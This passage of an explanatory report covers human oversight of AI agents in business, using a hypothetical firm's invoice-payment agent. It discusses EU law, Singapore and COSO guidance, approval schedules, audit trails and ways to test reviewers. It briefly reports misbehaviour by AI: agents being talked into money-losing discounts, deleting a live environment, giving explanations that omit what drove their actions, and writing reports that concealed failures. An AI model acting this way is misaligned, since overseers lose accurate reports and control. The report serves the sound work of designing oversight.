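Anthropic has published an account of Project Vend, which began in 2025 and in which a version of its Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees, and some enjoyed tricking it. In the first phase, Claudius lost money. It gave discounts to people who argued for them and sold metal cubes for less than they had cost.

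For the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and customers, and made it follow procedures. Claudius had tended to answer requests for new products immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it had to research both first. Its prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic, and the shop largely stopped losing money. Anthropic considered the procedures one of the most useful changes.

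Anthropic also added a second AI agent to act as chief executive, but this worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, both agents were willing, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

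Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures at about the same time, so the effect of each control is hard to isolate. Still, it makes sense that the procedure helped more. The procedure made Claudius collect facts it would otherwise have skipped, whereas the chief executive mostly gave a second opinion from a similar model. Alder would probably gain more by making its invoice agent check new bank details against the supplier's file than by creating an AI finance director to approve its payments.

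### What company accounts leave out

A case report can show step by step how a failure unfolded, which an average can't. A single case is enough to prove that an agent with an overly broad role can delete a live environment. Before launch, Alder could test its own agent for the same weakness by asking it, on a copy of the payment system, to change a supplier's bank details and then pay that supplier.

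Companies rarely publish the counts needed to work out how often such failures happen. Suppose AI tools contributed to one of Amazon's four severe incidents in March. If engineers used AI for half of their changes, that would be fewer incidents than expected from AI's share of changes. If they used it for 5%, it would be many more than expected, although one incident is too few to establish a rate in either case. Amazon's statement includes the number of incidents involving AI tools, but not the number of AI-assisted changes.

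The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. The Stack notes that AWS publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, though it routinely reviews incidents internally. The December outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper, and people who leak may have their own grievances, such as job cuts. Amazon sells agentic tools like the ones it uses, as GeekWire points out, so it benefits when an incident is blamed on a user's permissions. Executives at Block and Cloudflare described their reorganisations on stages and podcasts, but a company whose new structure had quietly failed would be unlikely to volunteer for such appearances.

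## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Amazon and Block decided for themselves how closely to supervise their agents. Laws limit that choice for some uses of AI, and official guidance advises on many others. We can learn from these texts what firms must or should do, but not whether the controls work, because a legislature can require a human reviewer without anyone having measured how many errors reviewers catch.

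### Which rules are binding

| Text | Status | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law | AI in listed uses, such as hiring, and in some regulated products | Applies from 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding law | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on individuals | Applied since May 2018 |
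| EU Platform Work Directive | Binds EU countries, which must pass their own laws | People who work through apps | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Any organisation using agents | January 2026, revised in May |
| COSO's guidance on generative AI | Guidance | Internal control | February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Management of AI systems | December 2023 |

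The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Alder Pumps would be a deployer. The duties on logging, human oversight and informing workers apply to high-risk systems and were due to take effect in August 2026. A few days before that deadline, an amending regulation postponed them, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates, which give a firm that uses an agent to rank job applicants about a year to prepare.

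Alder's invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses. Evaluating workers is a listed use, so the high-risk duties could apply if the agent also scored the clerks' speed and accuracy and Alder used those scores in appraisals.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies. Article 22 gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Rejecting a job applicant could fall under Article 22, but paying a company wouldn't, because a company isn't an individual. The European Commission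 has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation, according to White & Case.

The Platform Work Directive covers delivery riders, drivers and others who get work through an app. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 of the 27 EU countries missed the 2 December deadline for passing the laws it requires. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having passed these laws, and about half of the remaining countries as still debating theirs. In a country without such a law, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though the GDPR and existing national law still apply.

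The other three texts are not legally binding. Law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls Singapore's framework a best-practice guide. COSO is a private American body that five accounting and audit associations sponsor, including the Institute of Internal Auditors. KPMG (2026) distinguishes COSO's formal frameworks, which set authoritative expectations for internal control, from guidance like this, which helps firms apply them. Even so, many American listed companies use COSO's main framework for their legally required assessment of financial controls, and a customer can make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of a contract.

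### Who has to approve

The AI Act's human-oversight duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 14 alone, an agent could reject job applicants without a person approving each rejection first, if a competent person could monitor and reverse its decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit that arrangement.

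When a system performs remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter about dismissals. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. An agent could assign deliveries to a courier but couldn't decide to deactivate the courier's account. For other significant decisions, the requirements include access to human review and a way to contest decisions about working conditions, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). These rights may apply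 only after the software has acted.

Singapore's framework is specifically about agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), advises organisations to limit an agent's powers first and then define the checkpoints at which a person must give approval. It suggests four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. At Alder, a payment to a new bank account would meet at least the second trigger. A small price difference on a regular supplier's invoice might meet none of them.

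Researchers, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed on more graduated oversight, in which people approve some actions in advance, watch some as they happen and review some in batches, with AI helping to check. How closely they check depends on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and on how reliable the agent has proved. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, was one example. It asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

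Much of the material behind this consensus is developers' descriptions of their own products, and employees of several developers contributed to it. Their agreement shows that the approach is common but doesn't show that it prevents errors. The participants acknowledged that people stop scrutinising requests when they get too many. Relaxing checks on agents that have proven reliable also depends on an accurate count of errors, which approvers can't supply if they aren't paying attention.

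COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) also accepts that some transactions need no individual approval. In one of its examples, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it. Validating the threshold matters because an AI's stated confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Changing the threshold requires approval from more than one person, a record of the change, and a check of sample entries afterwards.

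### The approver's competence and authority

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An overseer who has to ask three other departments before pausing a hiring agent probably lacks the necessary authority.

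The Platform Work Directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and to protect these staff from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job, including when they override a decision. Without this protection, formal authority to override a decision is of limited use to staff whose managers penalise them for using it. *From Tool to Agent*, an interview study, found a problem that the protection addresses, which is that some organisations made workers justify any departure from the system.

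Required human oversight can still become a formality. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Johannes Walter of the German economic institute ZEW says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Experiments in which reviewers missed most planted errors support his concern. IAPP also warns that teams often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart can show that Alder has an accounts-payable manager, but not whether the manager has the training or time to review the agent's work.

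Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This is a weak safeguard, because a manager with 140 invoices to approve can be aware of automation bias and still miss errors. The deployer, not the provider, sets the manager's workload and targets. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers "necessary support", which might cover workload and targets, but neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

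European data-protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A firm therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely click "approve". In 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 may then apply even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

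COSO treats a firm as relying on an AI if the AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents and a manager approves them after looking only at the AI's output. The firm then needs evidence that the AI is working properly. The firm isn't relying on the AI if the manager, or whoever else is in charge of the control, repeats the matching on all or a sample of the entries and documents the review. By this test, a manager at Alder who approves from the agent's one-line summary hasn't provided an independent check.

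Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, would go further and replace human oversight with institutional oversight, which would require an organisation to justify its use of an algorithm and evaluate the arrangement before relying on it. None of the texts here requires a firm to prove in advance that its approvers catch errors, though Singapore's framework comes closer than most. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the framework recommends adapting human approval to account for automation bias, and using regular audits and real-time monitoring as well as checkpoints.

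### What the firm has to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Article 26 requires deployers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

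Article 12 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires logs to identify human reviewers only for remote biometric identification. A hiring agent's log might therefore meet the wording without naming the person who approved a rejection. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between a person and an AI, what happens at each oversight checkpoint, and who is responsible for the final decision.

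This is good advice, but the legal argument for requiring names is weaker. Legislators required them for one kind of system, which suggests that they deliberately left the requirement out for others. However, Article 12 requires logging appropriate to the system's purpose, and a bad hiring decision is hard to investigate without knowing who made it.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs of financial work. If Alder kept its invoice agent's logs for only that minimum, it would delete January's logs before its auditors arrived the following spring. Accounting and tax rules often require firms to keep invoices for longer, but an invoice alone doesn't show why the agent accepted a new bank account.

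COSO recommends evidence that is more useful to an auditor. Where a financial control relies on AI, the firm should document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose samples, and record how it resolved exceptions. Entries posted without human involvement need a full audit trail, and overrides need a written reason. COSO says the goal is traceability and the amount of documentation should match the risk.

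It also extends segregation of duties to the agent's settings. Firms should separate the people who can configure an AI from those who approve or review its output. If accountability for the two merges, as McKinsey expects, one executive could have overall responsibility, but different people would still have to change the settings and approve the results.

The Institute of Internal Auditors co-sponsored this guidance, which Lamb (2026) summarises in *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*, an article in the institute's magazine. Under the institute's general audit standards, internal auditors are also presumed to be less objective when they audit an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An auditor who had run Alder's invoice agent therefore shouldn't be the first to audit it.

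ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign AI roles, ensure that people are competent, keep documented evidence and carry out impartial internal audits. Its list of controls includes event logs but not segregation of duties, which appears in the related information-security standard, ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation can exclude listed controls if it justifies doing so. A certificate is evidence that an organisation has a working management system, but not that it stops one person or agent from both changing bank details and releasing a payment.

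### What staff have to know

Article 26 requires an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives, before using a high-risk system at work, that the workers will be subject to it. It doesn't explicitly require the employer to explain which decisions the agent can make alone or who can overrule it. The duty may also not cover the people who approve the agent's decisions. For example, a recruiter who reviews an agent's rejections is using the system but isn't necessarily subject to it. A separate duty requires the deployer to tell job applicants that it is using such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

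The AI Act's literacy duty already applies, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. White & Case reports that the 2026 amendments now require them only to take measures that support such understanding. A firm must still act, for example by providing training, but it faces less risk if a particular employee doesn't learn enough.

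The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can ask for an explanation of a significant decision, and the platform must give written reasons if it suspends their account or refuses to pay them. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

The voluntary guidance is more specific than the AI Act about what people who work with an agent should know. COSO recommends that everyone in the process understand their own role, the AI's limits and how to raise concerns. When a firm changes how an agent routes work, it should notify the people affected. Singapore's framework recommends transparency and training for an agent's users. A clerk at Alder would learn more from either approach than from a notice saying that the company uses AI.

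### Whether any of this requires redesign

None of these texts requires a firm to adopt a new hierarchy or remove a layer of managers. Article 26 of the AI Act explicitly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for human oversight. It requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", but a firm could often meet that duty by training an existing manager and giving them the power to stop the system.

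Some provisions affect how a firm organises its work. The Platform Work Directive can require more oversight staff and changes to disciplinary rules. Singapore's framework recommends dividing responsibilities among decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, and using contracts to set vendors' obligations on security, performance and data protection. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to whoever supervises it.

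COSO's guidance comes closest to redesign in the strict sense. It recommends that every AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it, and that the firm have a governance committee suited to its size. Where relevant, staff objectives should cover accuracy, safety and compliance with controls as well as how much people use AI. Such objectives would change how a firm measures people and correct the kind of imbalance found in the software company's target for merged code. But the guidance is advice, and a firm could follow it without changing who reports to whom.

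Some of these requirements apply before an AI system is used or changed, which gives some support to the necessity version of the redesign claim. An employer must inform workers before it starts using a high-risk system, and COSO wants firms to assess significant changes to an AI, including vendor updates, before they affect operations. Before launching its invoice agent, Alder could take equivalent steps by naming an owner, separating control of the agent's settings from payment approval, and telling the clerks what the agent may do. It could do this without changing the clerks' jobs or reporting lines.

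## Writing approval rules that staff can understand and audit

Even after Alder Pumps names an owner and separates powers, it still needs a rule that a clerk can look up. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, offers a template for one, called a delegation contract, which is an internal record and not a legal agreement. It lists the actions an agent may and may not take in one workflow, the evidence it needs before acting, the events that make it stop, the accountable owner and the people who can suspend the agent. It also has a version number and a review date. Any change to the model, its instructions or the firm's policy requires a new approval.

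Holmström illustrates the template with customer billing but doesn't test it in a firm. Researchers have tested some of what a firm would build around such a record, including the wording of rules and the layout of approval requests. Most of these studies were small, and none took place in an accounts department.

### The schedule for the invoice agent

Alder's schedule has two columns that Holmström's template lacks, one for each approver's deputy and one for what to do when nobody answers. The $500 limit comes from the earlier calculation for an attentive manager and an agent that gets 2% of invoices wrong.

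| Row | Agent's action | Limit | Conditions | Approver | Deputy | If nobody answers | Accountable owner | Version, expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match an invoice to an order and assign an account code | Any amount | Supplier, order and quantity agree | None | None | Not applicable | Accounts-payable manager | 1.0, 31 July 2027 |
| 2 | Pay without consent | $500 per supplier per week | Row 1 complete, price no more than 2% above the order, same bank account as the last payment | None | None | Not applicable | Accounts-payable manager | 1.0, 31 July 2027 |
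| 3 | Pay more than row 2 allows | Over $500 per supplier per week | Row 1 complete | Accounts-payable manager | Financial controller | Deputy after four working hours, then hold | Accounts-payable manager | 1.0, 31 July 2027 |
| 4 | Pay a price more than 2% above the order | Any amount | Buyer records a reason | Buyer who placed the order | Purchasing manager | Deputy after one working day, then hold | Purchasing manager | 1.0, 31 July 2027 |
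| 5 | Pay into a different bank account from last time | Any amount | A clerk has phoned the supplier on a number already on file | Accounts-payable manager | Financial controller | Deputy after four working hours, then hold, however late the payment | Accounts-payable manager | 1.0, 30 April 2027 |
| 6 | Change bank details, limits or its own permissions | Never | None | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable | Financial controller | 1.0, 31 July 2027 |

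The real schedule would list people's names beside the job titles. The weekly limit stops a supplier or a thief from splitting a $2,000 bill into five invoices of $400.

Three general clauses cover overlaps, gaps and expiry. If several rows apply, the agent needs every approval they list. If no row applies, or a fact is missing, the agent stops and asks the accounts-payable manager. When a row expires, the agent loses the power that row granted until the owner renews it.

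Clauses that settle conflicts between rows of an approval table can matter as much as the rows. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a panel of AI models applied written rules to the same scenarios. Telling the models to let specific terms override general ones reduced their disagreement on four of five rules and barely changed it on the fifth. People might respond differently to such an instruction, but a clerk with two conflicting rows also has to decide which one applies.

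People writing approval rules may be inclined to require consent for every kind of action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what happens when people without software backgrounds write their own rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

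The rule-writing group let through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who approved every action individually. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group without randomising them, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Row 5 adds a safeguard by requiring someone to phone the supplier before the manager can approve.

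### A $420 invoice with new bank details

A regular supplier bills Alder $420 for gaskets. The order, price and delivery all agree, and Alder has paid the supplier nothing else that week, so the invoice is under the $500 limit. But the supplier asks for payment into a new account, so the invoice fails the last condition in row 2, and row 5 applies.

The agent puts the payment for the gaskets on hold. A clerk phones the supplier on the number that was on file before the invoice arrived, since a forged invoice may carry the forger's own number. If the supplier confirms the change, the clerk records the call and a colleague in purchasing enters the new account. The accounts-payable manager then approves the payment. If the manager is away, the request goes to the financial controller after four working hours, and the payment stays on hold if neither answers.

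Holding the payment might cost Alder a small late fee. Paying a thief would cost $420 and could cost much more later, because the false account would become the last one Alder had paid, and the thief's next small invoice would pass row 2 without anyone seeing it. On the earlier invented figures, the phone call costs $15 and prevents an expected loss of about $20, so it is worthwhile even without counting later invoices.

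### Replacing words like "significant"

Suppose Alder had written instead that "staff must approve significant payments and changes". A clerk who judges significance by amount would let the $420 through, while a buyer who has dealt with a fraud would stop it, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the rule.

Common sense doesn't reliably settle such cases. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer-science students independently judged whether an agent should carry out 156 proposed actions or do something else, such as ask first. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.44 when they also had to choose between asking for approval, requesting a missing fact and refusing.

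Written policies leave room for disagreement. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) compared clients' AI policies with freelancers' interpretations, which varied widely except where clients explicitly prohibited AI. Freelancers tended to overestimate how much AI use clients meant to allow when clients discouraged it, and to underestimate it when clients encouraged it. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), annotators agreed only 65% to 74% of the time on whether an agent had complied with a policy. The paper recommends turning each clause into a condition that someone can check against logged events.

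| Vague wording | Wording that staff can check |
|---|---|
| A significant price difference | More than 2% above the price on the order |
| Unusual bank details | Any account other than the one Alder last paid |
| Confirmed with the supplier | A clerk phoned a number already on file |
| Reply promptly | Reply within four working hours |

Goals are vaguer still. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an experiment in which people reported die rolls for money. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% asked for honesty when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report for them, and 12% to 16% did when they only set a goal between accuracy and profit. The stakes were tiny, but a goal such as "keep costs down and suppliers happy" similarly lets a manager leave the awkward choices to the agent.

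Exact wording can produce silly results. Under row 4, a 25-cent difference on a $10 invoice goes to a buyer. Alder can correct this once someone notices, but it might never discover that its staff read "significant" in four different ways.

Clear wording also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different phrasings of one simple instruction. In three of the four combinations where phrasing made a significant difference, agents followed the conditional version less often than the direct or explained versions. The study used only one text for each style, so other differences in wording may have contributed. But Alder's schedule consists almost entirely of conditions, so the payment system should enforce them by refusing any payment to a changed account until it has both a call record and an approval.

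### Testing understanding with cases

Most staff will say they understand the schedule if asked, whether or not they do. In the survey for *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), 75% of 12 people said an agent's explanation made sense on first reading, but this measures their impression, not their ability to apply the policy. A better test is to give staff example cases and ask them who may decide each one.

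| Case | Who may decide under version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| A $420 invoice matches its order but names a new account | The accounts-payable manager, after a clerk's call |
| A $300 invoice is 1% above the order price | The agent |
| A $450 invoice comes from a supplier that Alder paid $200 on Monday | The accounts-payable manager |
| A $700 invoice is due today and the accounts-payable manager is on holiday | The financial controller |
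| A $10 invoice is 25 cents above the order price | The buyer |

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) turns disagreement over such cases into a score. If x is the share of people who think a rule permits a case, the score is 4 × x × (1 − x). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. If six of eight people at Alder thought the vague rule let the agent pay the $420, the score would be 0.75. Averaging the scores across cases gives a score for the whole rule, which Alder could compare with the score for a new draft.

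Dong and colleagues also ask separately whether the policy prohibits the case. Someone who answers no to both questions has probably found a gap in the policy. Alder also needs an answer key, because all eight people could agree and be wrong. They are most likely to get the $450 invoice wrong, since it is under $500 on its own.

Dong and colleagues had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. They then repeated the exercise with AI models simulating the people. The two rankings of the policies had a moderate correlation of 0.48. Asking a model directly how vague a policy sounded worked much less well. It got the order almost backwards for policies that the team had written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. Alder could let an AI model draft awkward cases, but its own staff should answer them. We do not yet know whether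 such tests predict disputes at work or reduce errors.

### What staff hear, and how they object

Before launch, each person at Alder should get the schedule and a page explaining what the agent will do, who answers for it, how to stop it and what the firm will record about staff. Any clerk could pause the agent, but only the financial controller could restart it. The page should also cover what will happen to the clerks' jobs, so that staff don't have to guess.

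People also need a way to object. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend separating a refusal of one action from a rejection of the whole approach. A clerk who refuses one payment may still agree with the rule, while a buyer who is tired of 25-cent differences wants the rule changed. At Alder, the row's owner could have ten working days to answer a challenge in writing, and both the challenge and the answer would be recorded.

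Staff may still be afraid to object. People Managing People recounts the European Data Protection Supervisor's description of a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy caseloads and little training. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because these drew attention from superiors. Counting recorded disagreements and checking what happened to the people who raised them would reveal more about whether staff feel able to object than the written policy does.

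If the buyer wins the argument about small differences, version 1.1 would require consent only when the price is more than 2% and more than $5 above the order. The announcement should show the old and new wording side by side, give the start date and list a few cases whose answers have changed. For example, the agent would now decide on the $10 invoice instead of the buyer. Staff could answer two or three new test cases before the change takes effect.

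### What an approval request should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request seems harmless unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

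| Request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence had a less certain effect. After adjustment, the last design might have reduced unsafe approvals by as much as 20 percentage points or increased them by 4. It didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such unsafe actions with each of the last two designs. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than Alder's manager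 would.

For the gaskets, Alder's request could contain:

- **Effect:** Alder will pay $420 into an account ending 7731, which it has never paid before. Later invoices from this supplier may also go there.
- **Reason for asking:** The account differs from the last one paid, so row 5 of version 1.0 applies.
- **Evidence:** The order and delivery agree. The request names the clerk who phoned the supplier and links to the call record and the old bank details.
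- **Missing evidence:** None. If the clerk had not reached the supplier, this line would state it.
- **Reversibility:** Alder may be unable to recover the money. It can wait until Friday without a late fee.

The manager could then approve, refuse, ask for more evidence or challenge the rule. The manager should not have a button to always approve this supplier, because Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference.

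The payment system should fill in these lines from its own records, so that the agent can't choose how to describe its proposal. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this by tracking which files and data an agent has used. It detected 89% of 120 test violations, but when records were incomplete, its detection of violations spread over several steps fell from 86% to 64%. A confident statement of the effect can therefore be wrong, so the approver must be able to open the evidence behind it.

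### Reviewing a finished task as a workflow

Some reviews happen only after the agent has finished. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the log of a completed task into a diagram. Each box is a step, and the lines show how data moved between steps. A reviewer can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again.

Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks such as screening CVs and sorting news articles. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%). They also answered 82% of questions about the process correctly with the diagram, compared with 57% without it.

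How people checked seems to have mattered as much as what they could see.

| Method of checking | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both separately | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources with each other | 17 of 23 |

One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed nothing was wrong. Participants chose their own methods, so those who checked carefully may have been better reviewers anyway. A more serious limitation is that every task contained an error. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the study can't show whether the diagram also causes false alarms.

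The diagram helped most when the error changed the path of the work. When the instructions had swapped the destinations of two groups of articles, five of six reviewers noticed with the diagram and one of six without it. When the agent had mistaken a fictional town for a European one, three of six noticed with the diagram and two of six without it. At Alder, a diagram would make a missing phone call easier to spot than a call to the wrong number. An AI model draws the diagram, so an auditor should compare it with the original log.

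### The audit trail, field by field

For the gaskets, the audit trail would contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Invoice number, supplier, times received and paid |
| Agent | The agent's own identity, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Rule | Version 1.0, row 5 |
| Facts used | The invoice, order, delivery record and last paid account, as they stood that day |
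| Proposed action | $420 to the account ending 7731 |
| Automatic checks | Order, price and delivery passed, bank account failed |
| Outside evidence | The clerk's name, the number dialled, the time and the supplier's answer |
| What the approver saw | A stored copy of the request, including any missing evidence |
| Decision | The approver's name and role, the time, the answer and any reason |
| Disagreement | Who objected, why, and what happened next |
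| Action taken | The amount and account on the bank's confirmation |
| Outcome | Any later complaint, refund or correction |
| Agent's explanation | Its stated reasons, labelled as the agent's own account |

Recording the rule version keeps an auditor from judging a March payment by a rule that Alder adopted in June. From the stored request, the auditor can tell whether an approver ignored a warning or never saw it. The record includes both the proposed and the actual payment because an agent or a faulty program could change the details after approval. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details reviewed, so any change needs a new approval.

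The agent's explanation comes last because it is the weakest evidence. An AI model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, and a plausible explanation may not match what led to the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which models' stated reasoning left out what had driven their behaviour, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures.

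Alder can test an explanation by changing the fact it mentions. If the agent attributes its proposal to the clerk's phone call, the analyst can rerun the case several times on a copy of the system with the call record removed. If the agent still proposes the payment every time, the call probably didn't cause the proposal.

### Three checks on whether the rule works

For the first check, an auditor picks 100 past payments at random. The auditor uses the recorded facts and the schedule in force on each payment's date to work out which approval it needed, then compares that with the approval it got. A program can do most of this if the conditions are as exact as those in the schedule. In a made-up example, 97 payments match, two went to new accounts without a call record, and one relied on an expired row. Alder can also test a draft rule on last month's invoices to see how many requests it would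 create.

Replaying can't detect false facts. If a clerk recorded a phone call that never happened, the payment passes.

The second check measures the approver's catch rate with planted errors. Over three months, someone outside the team slips 20 faulty invoices into the manager's queue, with the payment system set to block them whatever the manager decides. If the manager stops 12, the catch rate is 60%, but with only 20 invoices the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Given the earlier figures for error rate and review cost, that interval means the sensible approval limit could be between about $370 and $830. If the manager stopped 48 of 80 planted errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 48% to 71%.

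The average catch rate can also hide differences between types of error. If ten of the planted invoices had wrong prices and ten had false bank accounts, the manager might have caught three of the first kind and nine of the second. Alder would then want to improve its price checks and leave the bank checks alone. Wiles and colleagues and Anthropic have both used planted errors to measure reviewers, so the method is practical. Neither tested whether repeated planting keeps reviewers alert. Planting too many errors would probably make reviewers more vigilant than usual and inflate the catch rate.

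The third check samples outcomes. Someone picks 300 completed payments at random and compares them with evidence from outside the agent, such as suppliers' statements. If none is wrong, Alder can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. One error would raise that bound to about 1.6%. This check can uncover the invented phone call, since the real supplier will eventually complain that it hasn't been paid.

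An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 30 wrong payments among Alder's 3,000 invoices a month. A random sample of 300 might include only two or three changed bank accounts, so Alder should check every changed account separately.

### Who does the checking

The finance-systems analyst who configures the agent shouldn't run these checks. If the analyst misreads the 2% tolerance as applying to the price including tax and also writes the replay program, both the agent and the program will use the wrong figure, and every case will pass. A dishonest analyst could also easily hide a change this way.

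Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents move power within a firm towards whoever sets the agents' goals and permissions. Shariff proposes auditing that power directly and measuring how far a firm's documented authority differs from what people do. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result. Shariff hasn't yet tried the method in a firm, but the argument fits Alder, where changing one tolerance affects thousands of payments.

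Alder is too small for an audit department. The analyst could give an outside accountant read-only access to the logs, and the accountant could run the replays and choose the planted errors. A poor choice for this work is the financial controller, who approves payments when the manager is away.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose ways to keep reviewers competent:

- Rotate reviewers between tasks and enforce breaks.
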